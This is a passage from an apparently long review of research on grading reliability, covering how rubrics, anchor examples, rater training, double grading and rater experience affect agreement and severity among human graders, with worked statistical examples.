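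The difference between these tasks is probably how much of the judgement the rubric leaves to the grader. An answer about statistical inference either gives the right reason or doesn't. But a grader needs a sense of what is normal to decide how focused a weak essay is, or whether a team communicated "nearly always" or only often, and the rubric relies on that sense but cannot easily supply it. The movement scales only partly fit this explanation. Whether a hip extends too little also seems to have a definite answer, yet trained and untrained raters alike disagreed about it.

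It is harder to establish whether novices move toward experienced graders or both groups move toward the rubric. The two are indistinguishable in the statistics study because the instructor wrote the rubric, so moving toward the rubric also meant moving toward the instructor. The same is true of the gait form and its designers. Barkaoui's experienced raters kept bringing in their own criteria, which suggests that novices move more than experienced raters when someone else has written the scale.

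Rezaei and Lovorn's essay experiment comes close to having the four groups, if its education students, most of them teachers, count as experienced graders and its business students as novices. With the rubric, both groups shifted toward the polished but incomplete essay, the business students more so. The gap in how the two groups compared the essays fell from about 12 points to about 10, so they converged slightly on the worse answer. The rubric may not have been the cause, because the grading with it always came second.

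To separate the two kinds of movement, a study would need experienced graders who did not help write the rubric and who marked the same work before seeing the rubric.

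## Which parts of a structured grading procedure do the work?

Graders who receive a rubric usually also get other help, such as sample work, training or a discussion session, and any of these could explain why agreement rises. A few researchers have varied one part of the procedure at a time, or nearly so.

The parts may also reduce different errors. One might stop some graders from being harsher than others, while another helps graders agree on which essay is better. Studies that measure only one of these effects each can seem to contradict one another.

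### One score or several

With an analytic rubric, a grader makes several judgements instead of one, so errors have a chance to cancel out. Suppose a grader's error on any single judgement has a standard deviation of one point, and errors on different criteria have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *m* criteria then has a standard deviation of

√[(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*]

With five criteria and unrelated errors this is 0.45 points, less than half the error of a single judgement. If ρ is 1, the five scores repeat one judgement and the error stays at one point. Rezaei and Lovorn's figures for the polished essay imply a correlation of about 0.4, which would reduce the error only to 0.72 points. Even that reduction assumes a grader can judge organisation or use of sources as accurately as the whole essay. Rezaei and Lovorn's graders probably could not, since their analytic totals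 varied more than their unguided marks.

In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, Barkaoui (2007) had four teachers of English in Tunisia score 24 learners' essays, first with a holistic scale and then with one that scored each trait separately. The teachers agreed with each other more when they used the holistic scale. They also thought aloud while scoring a few of the essays, and their approach was much the same with either scale. Differences between the teachers were the main source of variation, both in the scores and in how they reached them. If graders form the same impression whichever scale they use, scoring traits separately gives their errors little chance to cancel out.

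The teachers used the holistic scale first, so they knew the essays better when they used the analytic one, but they may also have been more tired. There were only four teachers, so one unusual teacher could have decided the result.

An analytic scale may still help novices match experienced graders. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, a later study by Barkaoui found that novice and experienced raters were more alike in severity with analytic scales than with holistic ones. The two findings are compatible, because splitting the score into separate criteria could reduce the difference between the two groups while increasing the variation within each.

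Yes-or-no criteria split the judgement further. Park and Yan (2019), in *An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale*, used them to help raters reach a holistic score, not to replace it. Nine certified raters first scored 152 placement essays by learners of English on a holistic scale. Each rater was reasonably consistent, but they agreed relatively little with each other and used the scale in different ways. Park and Yan then turned the scale into yes-or-no criteria. The raters scored 200 essays with the new scale and another 100 with both, and their agreement and consistency improved considerably. Interviews and think-aloud recordings suggested that the criteria helped them break down the holistic scale, so they had less to consider at once.

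Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the raters had already scored 152 essays when they started on the new scale. Yes-or-no questions also inflate exact agreement. All nine raters held certificates, so the result doesn't show how the criteria would affect novices. In the smaller experiment with two professors and two teachers, a binary rubric reduced differences in severity within each pair but not between the pairs.

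### Spelling out what counts as evidence

A criterion such as "mathematical procedures" leaves the grader to decide which lines of working matter. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, compared a rubric of this kind with a checklist that specified in advance which lines matter. They mainly studied scoring by an AI model, but four human instructors also scored every answer.

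The problem came from a physics exam for first-year engineers. Someone throws a stone from the top of a 40-metre library at 20 metres per second, 30 degrees above the horizontal. Students had to work out how long the stone takes to land, its speed and direction when it does, and whether it reaches a pool that starts 50 metres away. (It lands in the pool, after about 4 seconds and 70 metres.)

The four instructors, who had all taught the course, wrote both rubrics together. With the first, they read the whole answer and scored it from 0 to 3 on each of six skills. The second listed the steps and results that earned points in each part of the problem. After practising on other answers, they used each rubric on ten different answers and did not discuss any answer while scoring. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC among the instructors, excluding the AI model.

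| | Skill rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting information from the problem | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Identifying the principles that apply | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Converting between forms, such as a vector's size and its components | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Carrying out the mathematics | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Total score | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The rows match the two rubrics' criteria by skill description, assuming the checklist's four problem-solving criteria follow the order in which Tang and colleagues describe them. The other two criteria in each rubric covered more clearly defined knowledge, such as recognising constant acceleration, and had ICCs of 0.84 to 0.93.

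Agreement was lowest on mathematics, even though algebra is either right or wrong, because the skill rubric required one score for algebra spread over three parts and didn't say how to add up mistakes. If a student solves the first part correctly and makes a mistake in the second, the wrong number carries through to everything after it, and four instructors can reasonably differ over whether that deserves a 3, a 2 or a 1. The checklist included a rule for adding up mistakes, and agreement on mathematics rose, though only to 0.60.

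The ICCs in Tang and colleagues' table appear to be reliabilities of a single instructor's score, although the paper describes them as reliabilities of the raters' average score. This reading is based on the instructors' published totals for the skill rubric, which give an ICC of 0.88 for one instructor and 0.97 for the average of four.

The instructors agreed less on answers of middling quality, but the ICCs exaggerate the difference. With the skill rubric, the ICC was 0.92 for the seven very good or very poor answers and 0.28 for the three in between. Those three had average scores between 11.5 and 14.25 out of 18, and an ICC is low when the work varies so little. The four scores for a middling answer had a standard deviation of about 2 points, against 1.5 for the rest.

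In the published scores for the three middling answers, the most lenient instructor averaged 14.7 and the most severe 10.7, but they put the answers in a similar order. The consistency ICC, which ignores severity, works out at 0.54. The instructors therefore disagreed about partly correct work mainly over how many points to take off, rather than which answer was better.

With the checklist, the ICC for middling answers was 0.89. The two figures for middling answers are not comparable, because only one answer in the checklist round averaged between 7 and 16 points out of 20. The middle group in that round must have included answers of very different quality, and that variation alone raises an ICC.

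A comparison in points is safer. The typical standard deviation of the four scores for one answer fell from 1.8 points out of 18 to 1.4 out of 20. Three answers in the checklist round earned full marks from everyone, compared with one in the earlier round. Without those answers, the figures are 1.9 out of 18 and 1.6 out of 20, or 11% and 8% of the scale. The gain is real but modest, and the instructors' extra practice may account for part of it. Ten answers per rubric are also too few for a precise estimate.

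### Anchor examples

An anchor example illustrates a score with a sample of work instead of a description. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) compared anchors with two alternatives. They randomly assigned 36 undergraduates in Utrecht, who received no training for the task, to score letters by upper-primary pupils. The pupils had written to a fictional company to complain about a promotion for either a chocolate bar or Smurf figures.

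The first group of students rated their overall impression of each letter from 1 to 10, with five aspects of writing in mind. The second group answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each letter, such as whether it had a formal salutation. The third group placed each letter on a scale marked by five sample letters at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, each with a short explanation of its score.

The reliability of one rater ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, and no procedure was significantly better than another. But Bouwer and colleagues calculated it from Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency and ignores differences in how severely raters grade. Their analysis of the sources of variance gives a different result. The last two rows of the table follow from the variance shares they published and apply to scores on a single writing task.

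| | Overall impression | Anchor letters | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance due to raters' severity | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Consistency ICC, one rater | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, one rater | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

With anchors and checklists, the raters were still about as good at telling better letters from worse ones. Almost all the benefit came from moving the raters to a common standard. A school would therefore gain a lot when comparing pupils marked by different teachers, but little when ranking pupils within one teacher's class. The estimates of rater severity are rough, because only four to seven raters scored each task with each procedure.

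One drawback of the checklist was that 27% of the variance in scores came from pupils doing better on one of the two letters than the other, compared with 18% for anchors and 10% for overall impressions. This is probably because some of the checklist's questions applied to only one task, such as whether the pupil mentioned the eight points already collected. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that a dependable score for a pupil's writing in general would require four tasks and two raters per task with anchors, but at least three raters per task with either of the other methods.

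Anchors take effort to prepare, so it matters whether one set can serve several tasks. Bouwer and colleagues gave ten other students a 15-minute training session and one of the two sets of anchor letters. The students scored letters on the same topic as their anchors, then letters of complaint on the other topic, and finally letters advising a classmate on getting good grades for writing. The change of topic made no significant difference to reliability. When the genre changed, the reliability of a single rater in the group with Smurf anchors fell significantly, from about 0.70 for complaints on the other topic to about 0.51 for the letters of advice. The fall for the group with Yummy anchors was smaller and not significant. The advice letters always came last, so fatigue may have contributed.

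Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, came close to testing anchors without a rubric. Twenty experienced teachers of English scored 100 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. In the first session, they had no rubric or training, only a set of answers that already had scores. Their severity and internal consistency were still typical of working language tests. Either the scored answers gave the teachers enough to align their standards, or experienced teachers already share a rough standard for spoken English. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group scored without examples.

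*Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, Davis's longer account of the same project, considers why examples might matter so much. Some psychologists argue that people judge size or quality by comparing something with others they remember, not by applying an absolute rule. Two findings fit this view. Davis found a small but significant correlation between each score and the one the teacher had given just before, and all nine examiners in the dental school study ranked essays against each other. If graders compare essays anyway, they are better off comparing them with fixed examples than with the previous essay.

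Another of Davis's tests did not support the idea. Teachers were worse at telling two answers apart when they heard them in a row and had to decide whether they deserved the same score than when they scored each answer separately. Many said it was hard to remember the details of the first answer while judging the second. Written work may suit comparison better, because a grader can look back at it.

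The most accurate of the twenty teachers replayed the examples more often and spent longer on each score. This could mean that checking against examples improves accuracy, or only that careful people check more often and also score more accurately.

### Training and screening

After the first session, the teachers in Davis's study saw the rubric, heard examples with an explanation of each score, and practised scoring, seeing the reference score after each answer. Their scores then matched more often and correlated more strongly with each other and with the reference scores, but their severity changed little. Most of the remaining difference between the teachers was apparently in how they judged particular answers, and the training improved that.

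Davis had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. But the teachers scored 100 answers in each of three sessions after the training, and their consistency improved little, although their scores kept moving closer to the reference scores. Practice therefore probably doesn't explain the earlier gain. The experiment can't show how much the rubric contributed, because the teachers received it together with the training.

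*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, by Yigal Attali, summarises a 1998 study by the language-testing researcher Sara Weigle. She studied eight experienced raters and eight teaching assistants who had never rated essays. Before training, the teaching assistants varied more in severity and were less consistent than the experienced raters. After training, the two groups were about equal in both respects, and the raters as a whole had improved.

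Weigle's 1994 study found that training did not raise agreement between raters, according to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*. Weigle wrote that training could not turn raters "into duplicates of each other" but could make each one more consistent. Both studies support the claim that training makes individual raters more consistent, but they differ on whether it also brings raters closer to each other.

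Attali's own experiment used very little training. He recruited 48 people online, none with substantial grading experience, and had them score 20 essays on a six-point scale. After each essay they saw the correct score, earning three points for matching it and one for being off by one. The session took 32 minutes on average, including less than five minutes on the scoring guide and other materials before scoring began. To continue, recruits needed at least 38 of 60 points. Eighteen succeeded, and 14 of them went on to score another 100 essays.

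Those 14 new raters closely matched the 16 experienced raters in average score and reliability, but the sources of variance in their scores differed. Differences in severity made up 5% of the variance in the new raters' scores and 10% in the experienced raters', while unexplained variation made up 34% and 27%, respectively. The typical new rater's scores correlated at 0.77 with the reference scores, against 0.88 for the experienced raters. This comparison favoured the experienced raters, because the reference scores were averages of their own scores. Both groups' scores predicted equally well how the same students had scored on a different essay.

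The result reflects screening at least as much as training. The most common score was 4, which the experienced raters gave 42% of the time. If the 20 training essays had the same mix of scores, someone who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would have earned about 35 points, and the median recruit earned 35. Half of the recruits therefore did no better than that, and the pass mark removed all of them.

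Attali did not test the recruits before giving them feedback, so the 14 who continued may have learned the standard in half an hour or already known it. He thinks they learned it, because Diederich's untrained readers spread their grades across most of the scale. But Diederich and colleagues did not remove anyone for disagreeing. Testing the training itself would require other recruits to score the same 20 essays without seeing the correct scores.

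Other programmes have taken much more time. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes one by Harsch and Martin in which 13 novices spent two months scoring and discussing more than 1,700 pieces of writing, rewriting the rubric's descriptions as they went. Agreement rose when the novices used the revised version. They may have agreed more because the wording was clearer, because they had written it themselves, or because they had two months of practice.

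The same article proposes a two-to-four-hour session that borrows from this approach. Raters read an essay without a rubric and write each feature they notice on a sticky note. They then match the notes to the rubric's descriptions before they see how the descriptions translate into scores. Nobody has tested whether this works better than explaining the rubric to raters directly.

The benefits of training appear to last for weeks, at least with reminders. Davis's teachers kept their gains for about three weeks, but they reviewed the rubric and listened to examples before every session. The three statistics undergraduates who improved kept theirs for ten weeks. Attali describes a study by Lim of 11 raters who scored regularly for months, which is itself a kind of reminder. Some novices were out of line in severity or consistency at the start, but these differences disappeared in later months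 and did not return.

A grader's attention can drift even with a good rubric. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a study by Joe, Harmes and Hickerson in which eight faculty experts and eight undergraduates learned to score speeches with a rubric that listed 39 features. At first the undergraduates kept to the listed features more consistently than the experts. Over time the undergraduates paid less attention to those features and more to things the rubric left out, such as whether the speaker used note cards. Large testing programmes guard against drift by making raters pass a short test before every scoring shift.

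### Checking scores after grading

Training and anchors act on graders before they score. Testing programmes also check the scores afterwards, usually by having a second person grade some or all of the work. A typical procedure for essays marked out of ten might run as follows:

1. Two graders score each essay separately, without seeing each other's scores.
2. If the scores are no more than two points apart, the essay receives their average.
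3. If the gap is larger, a third grader scores the essay, also without seeing the other scores, and a rule combines the three.
4. Throughout the process, the organisers slip in essays with known scores and compare each grader's scores on them with the reference scores.

The second score improves reliability in the simplest way, because averaging two scores reduces error even if the graders never notice or settle a disagreement. Attali cites a 1987 study by Breland and colleagues in which a test of two essays had a reliability of 0.59 when one rater scored each essay and 0.70 when two did.

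The review of large gaps between graders' scores is harder to evaluate. If each grader's error has a standard deviation of one point and neither grader is more severe, about 16% of essays will have a gap of more than two points. If one grader is a point more severe than the other, about 26% will. The share of essays sent for review is therefore a rough signal of how well the graders agree.

If the two graders' errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the gap between their scores is unrelated to how far the average is from the correct score. For an essay that deserves a 7, scores of 5 and 9 average out to the correct mark, while two scores of 9 pass without review even though both are two points too high. The rule for combining the three scores therefore matters. The table shows the typical error in the final mark for essays sent to review, assuming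 the third grader is as accurate as the other two.

| Final mark | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the two original scores, with no review | 0.71 |
| Average of all three scores | 0.58 |
| Third grader's score alone | 1.00 |
| Average of the third score and the nearer original score | 1.02 |

Under these assumptions, replacing the two scores with a third makes the mark less accurate, and so does discarding the score that differs most from the others. Using the third score alone is justified only if the person who gave it is considerably more accurate than the other two graders.

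Graders sometimes make blunders, such as skipping a page or entering an 8 as a 3. If one grader gives 2 to an essay that deserves an 8 and the other two both give it 8, the average of all three is 6, and dropping the outlier gives the correct mark. A large gap between marks also helps to identify essays that are harder to grade. An organiser can read a sample of the essays sent for review to see whether most of the gaps come from blunders or from ordinary differences of judgement, then decide whether to drop the outlier or average all three marks.

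Double grading misses errors that both graders share. If everyone on a team is a point too generous, their scores will agree and no essay will go to review. Seeded essays can reveal this because each grader's score is compared with a reference score instead of a colleague's. They also show which of two disagreeing graders has moved away from the standard.

Each grader must score enough seeded essays to separate a change in severity from chance. If the error in a single score has a standard deviation of one point, the average error over *n* seeded essays has a standard error of 1/√*n*. Using the usual criterion of two standard errors, it takes about 4 seeded essays to detect a grader who is one point too severe, and about 16 to detect one who is half a point too severe. If one essay in twenty is seeded and a grader scores 100 a day, detecting a half-point shift takes more than three days.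 The reference scores must also be sound, or the organisers will correct graders who were right.

Programmes can apply the same method before graders start. Under one standard that Attali cites for essays on a six-point scale, a trainee must give the correct score to at least 25 of 50 essays and be off by more than one point on no more than two.

### Agreement before and after discussion

In many studies, graders discuss their disagreements and settle on a score. This is a sensible way to reach a final mark, but agreement measured after the discussion can't be compared with agreement between independent graders. Suppose two graders give the same score to 60 of 100 essays, then discuss the other 40 until they agree. Exact agreement rises from 60% to 100%, and would have reached 100% even with a poor rubric or none.

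Having a third person grade each essay can also make agreement look better than it is, even without discussion. If three equally accurate graders score an essay independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of one point, any two of them differ by 1.13 points on average. If the organisers keep only the two closest scores, the average difference falls to 0.45 points, although the graders are no more accurate.

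Agreement reached through discussion is especially misleading in studies comparing experienced and novice graders. A novice may give way to a senior colleague out of politeness, or because the colleague argues with more confidence. Their final scores then match perfectly, even if the novice would grade the next essay exactly as before. A researcher has to ask both graders to score new essays separately to find out whether the novice has learned anything.

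Discussion before scoring does not cause this problem if the graders practise on different work. The physics instructors discussed sample answers that were not among the 20 they later scored, so their ICCs measure independent agreement after calibration. If they had discussed the same answers, some of the agreement could have come from remembering what they had decided. A study that uses adjudication should report the scores given before it, the share of pieces that needed it, and how often the final score matched each grader's original score. If the final scores nearly always match the senior grader's, adjudication has mostly replaced the novice's judgement with the expert's.

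## Why do experienced graders often mark more strictly?

Experienced graders often give lower marks than novices when the two disagree. In Barkaoui's study, experienced essay raters were harsher than novices. In Berlin, experts rated teamwork lower than novices did, by about a tenth of the scale. The student teachers in Seoul also marked above the reference scores on average. But other researchers have found no difference, or stricter novices, so it helps to check how large and general the pattern is before trying to explain it.

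### How large the difference is

Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore (2022), in *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, asked 164 English teachers in Malaysia to each score six lower-secondary pupils' recorded speaking tests. The teachers all used the same analytic rubric and gave each pupil seven scores from 0 to 5. In a many-facet Rasch model, estimated severity rose from −0.20 logits for teachers who had never rated the national speaking test to −0.06 for those with one to three years of rating and 0.03 for those with four to six.

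Teachers with no rating experience were 0.23 logits more lenient than the most experienced group, which multiplies their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 1.26. If a teacher from the most experienced group had a 50% chance of giving a pupil the higher score, a teacher with no rating experience would have a chance of about 56%. Average scores of 2 and 3 are about 2.3 logits apart on this scale, so the gap amounts to a tenth of a point per score, or 0.7 points out of a pupil's total of 35.

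Individual teachers differed much more than the two groups did. The published statistics imply that severity had a standard deviation of about one logit among teachers with the same rating experience, so experience accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore found the difference between the groups statistically significant, but their test allowed only for the limited number of ratings, not for which teachers were sampled. Another 63 teachers without experience would have had a different average. Allowing for this gives the 0.23-logit gap a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

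It is also uncertain which group marked more strictly, because the published rating counts don't match the group sizes. Each teacher gave 42 scores, so each group's count should be 42 times its number of teachers.

| Rating experience | Teachers | Ratings they would give | Ratings reported | Severity (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2,646 | 1,837 | −0.20 |
| 1–3 years | 44 | 1,848 | 2,384 | −0.06 |
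| 4–6 years | 57 | 2,394 | 2,607 | 0.03 |

Forty-four teachers can't have given 2,384 ratings. The reported counts fit groups of 44, 57 and 63 teachers, in that order, to within 2%, so the labels may be on the wrong rows. If so, the teachers with no rating experience were the most severe. The counts for the shortest and longest teaching careers also seem to be swapped. In their discussion, Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore describe severity falling with years of teaching, but their table shows the most experienced teachers as the strictest. Only the original data could show which labels are right.

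*Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment* (Khamboonruang, 2023) reports a clearer ordering among far fewer graders. Three teachers at a Thai university wrote an analytic rubric together and used it to mark opinion essays that 42 students wrote for an examination. The most severe teacher had about 25 years of experience, the next about 20, and the most lenient about seven. Three teachers would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The three instructors in Kuwait also differed in severity, although their careers were about equally long.

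Zribi and Smaoui (2021), in *Rater-task interaction effects on testing EFL learners' written performances*, compared larger groups of teachers in Tunisia. Twenty-five with more than ten years of rating experience and 25 with one to three years scored 60 essays by students of English. Zribi and Smaoui describe the experienced group as harsher, with a mean severity of 4.36 logits against 3.80. But these figures are averages of each group's range, from its most lenient rater to its most severe. They show that severity varied more among the experienced raters, but not whether those raters gave lower marks.

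### Novices who marked more harshly

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), which Attali summarises, provides the clearest result in the other direction. Eight experienced and eight new raters scored essays from an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the new raters tended to be more severe than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap, although individual raters still differed significantly in severity.

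Meadows and Billington describe a 1999 follow-up in which the new raters' extra severity depended on the essay title and disappeared after training. According to Zribi and Smaoui, the new raters were harsher on a task that asked students to comment on a graph. One plausible reason is that experienced raters know how badly most students handle such a task, while newcomers compare each answer with a good one. Meadows and Billington also cite Ruth and Murphy, who found that trainee teachers gave lower marks than experienced markers, though the difference was not significant.

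The same tendency appeared in a national examination. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol study, analysed checks on the people who marked the 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds in England. In each check, the markers scored samples that a panel of experts had already marked. In the first check after training, new markers were 0.9 marks too severe on the shorter writing task and experienced markers were 0.4 marks too severe. By the fifth check, the new markers had become more lenient by about half a mark and the experienced markers by a quarter, so both had moved towards the panel. On the longer task, neither group differed significantly from the panel, but the senior markers were 0.8 marks too generous. The differences and the samples of work were small, and the markers knew they could lose the job if they did poorly.

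Other large comparisons found almost no link between experience and marking quality. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, recruited 57 people with English degrees to mark an earlier version of the same test: 17 graduates with no teaching experience, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers who had never marked the test and 9 experienced markers. All had two days of training and feedback on a first sample, then marked the work of the same 98 pupils.

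| Group | Average distance from the chief marker's total, out of 100 | Correlation with the chief marker, total | Correlation, Shakespeare reading task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Trainee teachers | 6.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Teachers | 6.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Experienced markers | 6.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the chief marker's. Teaching experience helped markers to rank the Shakespeare answers as the chief marker did, possibly because they knew what pupils learn about the plays in class. These distances don't show direction, though, so two groups can both be seven marks away from the chief marker when one marks too high and the other too low. Meadows and Billington report from Royal-Dawson's 2004 account that a check for leniency found no difference between the groups except on one reading sub-test, where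 the experienced markers were more lenient.

*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) examined whether severity drifts during marking and whether experience matters. According to *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), it found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate, and that their accuracy changed over time in similar ways. But individual raters were unstable, so experience was a poor guide to how a particular rater would mark on a given day. The 2022 study covers 1,329 raters in a large American testing programme and about 645,000 of their scores on answers that experts had already scored. Raters' results on the qualifying test predicted their accuracy, but experience and education did not. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, by Meadows and Billington, reports similar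 results for 359 people marking English papers for 16-year-olds. Examiners, trainee teachers and undergraduates were equally accurate overall, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates.

These studies all compare different people, so they can't show what happens to one person who gains experience. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) followed 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019 and found that they became slightly more lenient as they gained experience. This doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because raters gained experience as the years passed. In a companion study of the same data, Neittaanmäki found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient over the decade.

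Selection can also distort comparisons between experienced markers and novices. Testing programmes drop markers whose scores are out of line, so their experienced group no longer includes the most extreme markers. Schools and universities don't drop teachers for marking severely, so their experienced group includes everyone who stayed.

Much of the conflict between the studies could come from differences in the quality of the essays being graded. Kim's student teachers were too generous to the weak essay, by 0.9 points per criterion, and too harsh on the strong one, by 0.7. If 44% of the essays had been like the weak one and 56% like the strong one, the same student teachers would have been neither lenient nor harsh on average. With a larger share of strong essays, they would have looked harsh. A study that reports only average severity can therefore make novices look lenient or harsh, depending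 on how good the students were.

### Finding more errors or demanding more

A grader can give lower marks by noticing more faults or by penalizing the same faults more heavily. Suppose 50 of 100 mathematical proofs contain an error, and two graders fail a proof only when they find an error. Grader A finds 90% of the errors, so A fails 45 proofs and passes 55. Grader B finds 60%, so B fails 30 and passes 70. A looks much stricter even though both apply the same standard.

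Grader C finds the same errors as B, but also fails one in five of the remaining proofs because some step looks doubtful. The remaining proofs are 20 flawed ones whose errors C missed and 50 sound ones, so C fails 4 more flawed proofs and 10 sound ones.

| Grader | Flawed proofs failed, of 50 | Sound proofs failed, of 50 | Proofs passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds 90% of errors | 45 | 0 | 55 |
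| B: finds 60% of errors | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| C: finds 60%, also fails on doubt | 34 | 10 | 56 |

A and C have nearly the same pass rate, and a measure of severity such as the one in the Rasch model would hardly tell them apart. Only A is good at finding errors. The difference is visible in the sound proofs, because better detection changes the marks of flawed work alone, while a stricter threshold lowers the marks of sound work too. If *H* is the share of flawed proofs that a grader fails and *F* the share of sound ones, then

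detection rate = (*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

For C this is (0.68 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.60, the same as for B. The formula assumes that C doubts sound proofs at the same rate as flawed proofs whose error C missed. If C doubts the flawed ones more often, the formula counts the excess as detection, which is reasonable because those doubts contain some information.

This test requires work whose errors are known, such as sound proofs in which someone has planted a mistake, though planted errors may be easier to find than the ones students make. The sample also needs to include sound work, because otherwise the extra proofs C fails would look like skill at finding errors. It needs enough flawed proofs too, since the 30-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 8 points with 50 of them but about 18 with 10, in which case the difference could be luck.

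Marks out of ten can help show why experienced graders are stricter. If they mark sound answers as high as novices do but flawed answers lower, they are probably finding more flaws. If they mark both lower by about the same amount, they hold a higher standard.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

None of the researchers above planted errors for graders to find, so the evidence on whether experienced graders find more errors is indirect. Zribi and Smaoui recorded four experienced raters and four novices thinking aloud as they marked. The novices talked more about how frequent and serious the language errors were, while the experienced raters talked more about ideas, structure and style. In Barkaoui's study, however, the experienced raters gave language accuracy more weight than the novices did. What graders say aloud is also a poor measure of what they notice, because an experienced grader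 may deduct marks for a familiar mistake without mentioning it.

Detection clearly wasn't the reason for the scores of 4 and 10 that Solution E received, since both graders had noticed the missing explanation.

Experienced graders may be stricter only on some kinds of work. In Zribi and Smaoui's study, 16 of the 25 experienced raters were more severe on stories than on argumentative essays, while 18 of the 25 novices were more severe on the argumentative essays. Zribi and Smaoui suggest that the experienced raters expected original stories and were disappointed by plain chronological accounts. Meadows and Billington describe a Japanese test for Australian tour guides in which language teachers marked grammar, vocabulary and fluency more harshly, people from the tourist industry marked pronunciation more harshly, and the two groups were equally severe overall. Graders seem to be strictest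 about what their own work has taught them to value, so an average across criteria can hide differences in their standards.

Graders also differ in how readily they give the benefit of the doubt. Herridge and colleagues found that readiness to infer understanding was related to grades only among experienced instructors. This suggests that these instructors have more settled policies about missing steps, but it doesn't show that the policies are stricter. Most of the physics professors Henderson and colleagues interviewed were as trusting as many of the new teaching assistants. A test with known errors could examine this directly by adding a third kind of proof that is correct but leaves a step unjustified. Graders who insist on evidence would mark these proofs down, while graders who merely find more errors would not.

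Feeling answerable for a mark could push it in either direction. The two less experienced teachers at the Thai university marked their own classes less severely than expected and each other's classes more severely. Perhaps they felt more answerable to students they knew, or gave them credit for work outside the exam. The most experienced teacher showed no such pattern. The 2008 test markers in England were answerable to the organisation that employed them, and the newest, who presumably had most to prove, began by marking too low. But the experienced markers faced the same checks, so we can't separate the effects of accountability and inexperience from this evidence. That would require telling some graders, chosen at random, in advance that they would have to defend their marks.

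The idea that novices are generous when unsure has had one partial test. Honko, Neittaanmäki and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond literacy and competency*, asked 23 raters of a Finnish writing test how uncertain they felt and compared the answers with 12,118 of their ratings. Uncertainty was not related to severity or leniency, and it did not fall with experience. All 23 rated for a national examination, so the result may not hold for someone marking essays for the first time. Kim's figures suggest that unsure novices move towards the middle of the scale, which raises scores only for weak work.

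Strictness also varies with personality. For a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Examining the role of rater personality in L2 speaking tests*, 86 teachers of English in Japan scored 12 video-recorded speaking tests and filled in a personality questionnaire. More experienced teachers were more lenient, as were more agreeable ones, while extraverted teachers were more severe. Experience and agreeableness together explained 19% of the differences in severity.

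Explanations for how strictly experienced graders mark are easy to make up after the fact. In their review of earlier work, Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore give reasons why experienced raters are strict, such as a more critical and analytical way of thinking. In their discussion, they suggest that experienced teachers are lenient because years in the classroom make them more realistic about how pupils learn a language, while new teachers are zealous and idealistic. Both explanations are believable, but without a test that separates the errors graders notice from the standards they apply, either can fit whichever result a study produces.

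### When the rubric changes severity

Severity also depends on the rubric. Graders gave lower marks with a rubric in the dental study by Bains and colleagues and in Rezaei and Lovorn's essay study. But in the British experiment of 1936, teachers marked more generously with a weighted marking scheme than by impression.

Jeong (2015), in *Rubrics in the classroom*, also found that marks rose when teachers used a rubric. Five teachers at a Korean university, with 5 to 12 years of experience, graded 20 short descriptive essays by learners of English on a six-step scale from C to A+. They then regraded five of the essays with a rubric, and every teacher's average rose by between 0.2 and 1 step. No teacher's change was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with five essays each.

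Nearly all the increase came from two essays that every teacher regraded. Their averages rose from 2.4 to 3.4 and from 2.2 to 3.4, a total gain of 11 steps across the ten grades. The other 15 grades rose by one step in total. The rubric therefore had a large effect on two essays with low grades and almost none on the rest.

In interviews, the teachers said that without a rubric they had concentrated on errors, and grammar was the reason they gave most often for a grade. Jeong had designed the rubric to stress ideas and the author's "voice". One teacher decided that run-on sentences mattered less if the details supported the main idea. Another raised an essay from C+ to B+ because it showed some personal voice. The teachers also found the descriptions of each grade lenient. They always used the rubric second, so rereading the essays may have contributed to the change.

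Rezaei and Lovorn's rubric also gave most of its weight to content and organisation, but their graders' marks fell, so emphasising ideas over errors is evidently not enough to make marks more generous. Graders can use a criterion to reward or to deduct, and its wording and the students' work determine which they do more often. A teacher can raise a grade for "some evidence of an author's voice", while a criterion for citing sources leads graders to deduct points from an essay that cites none.

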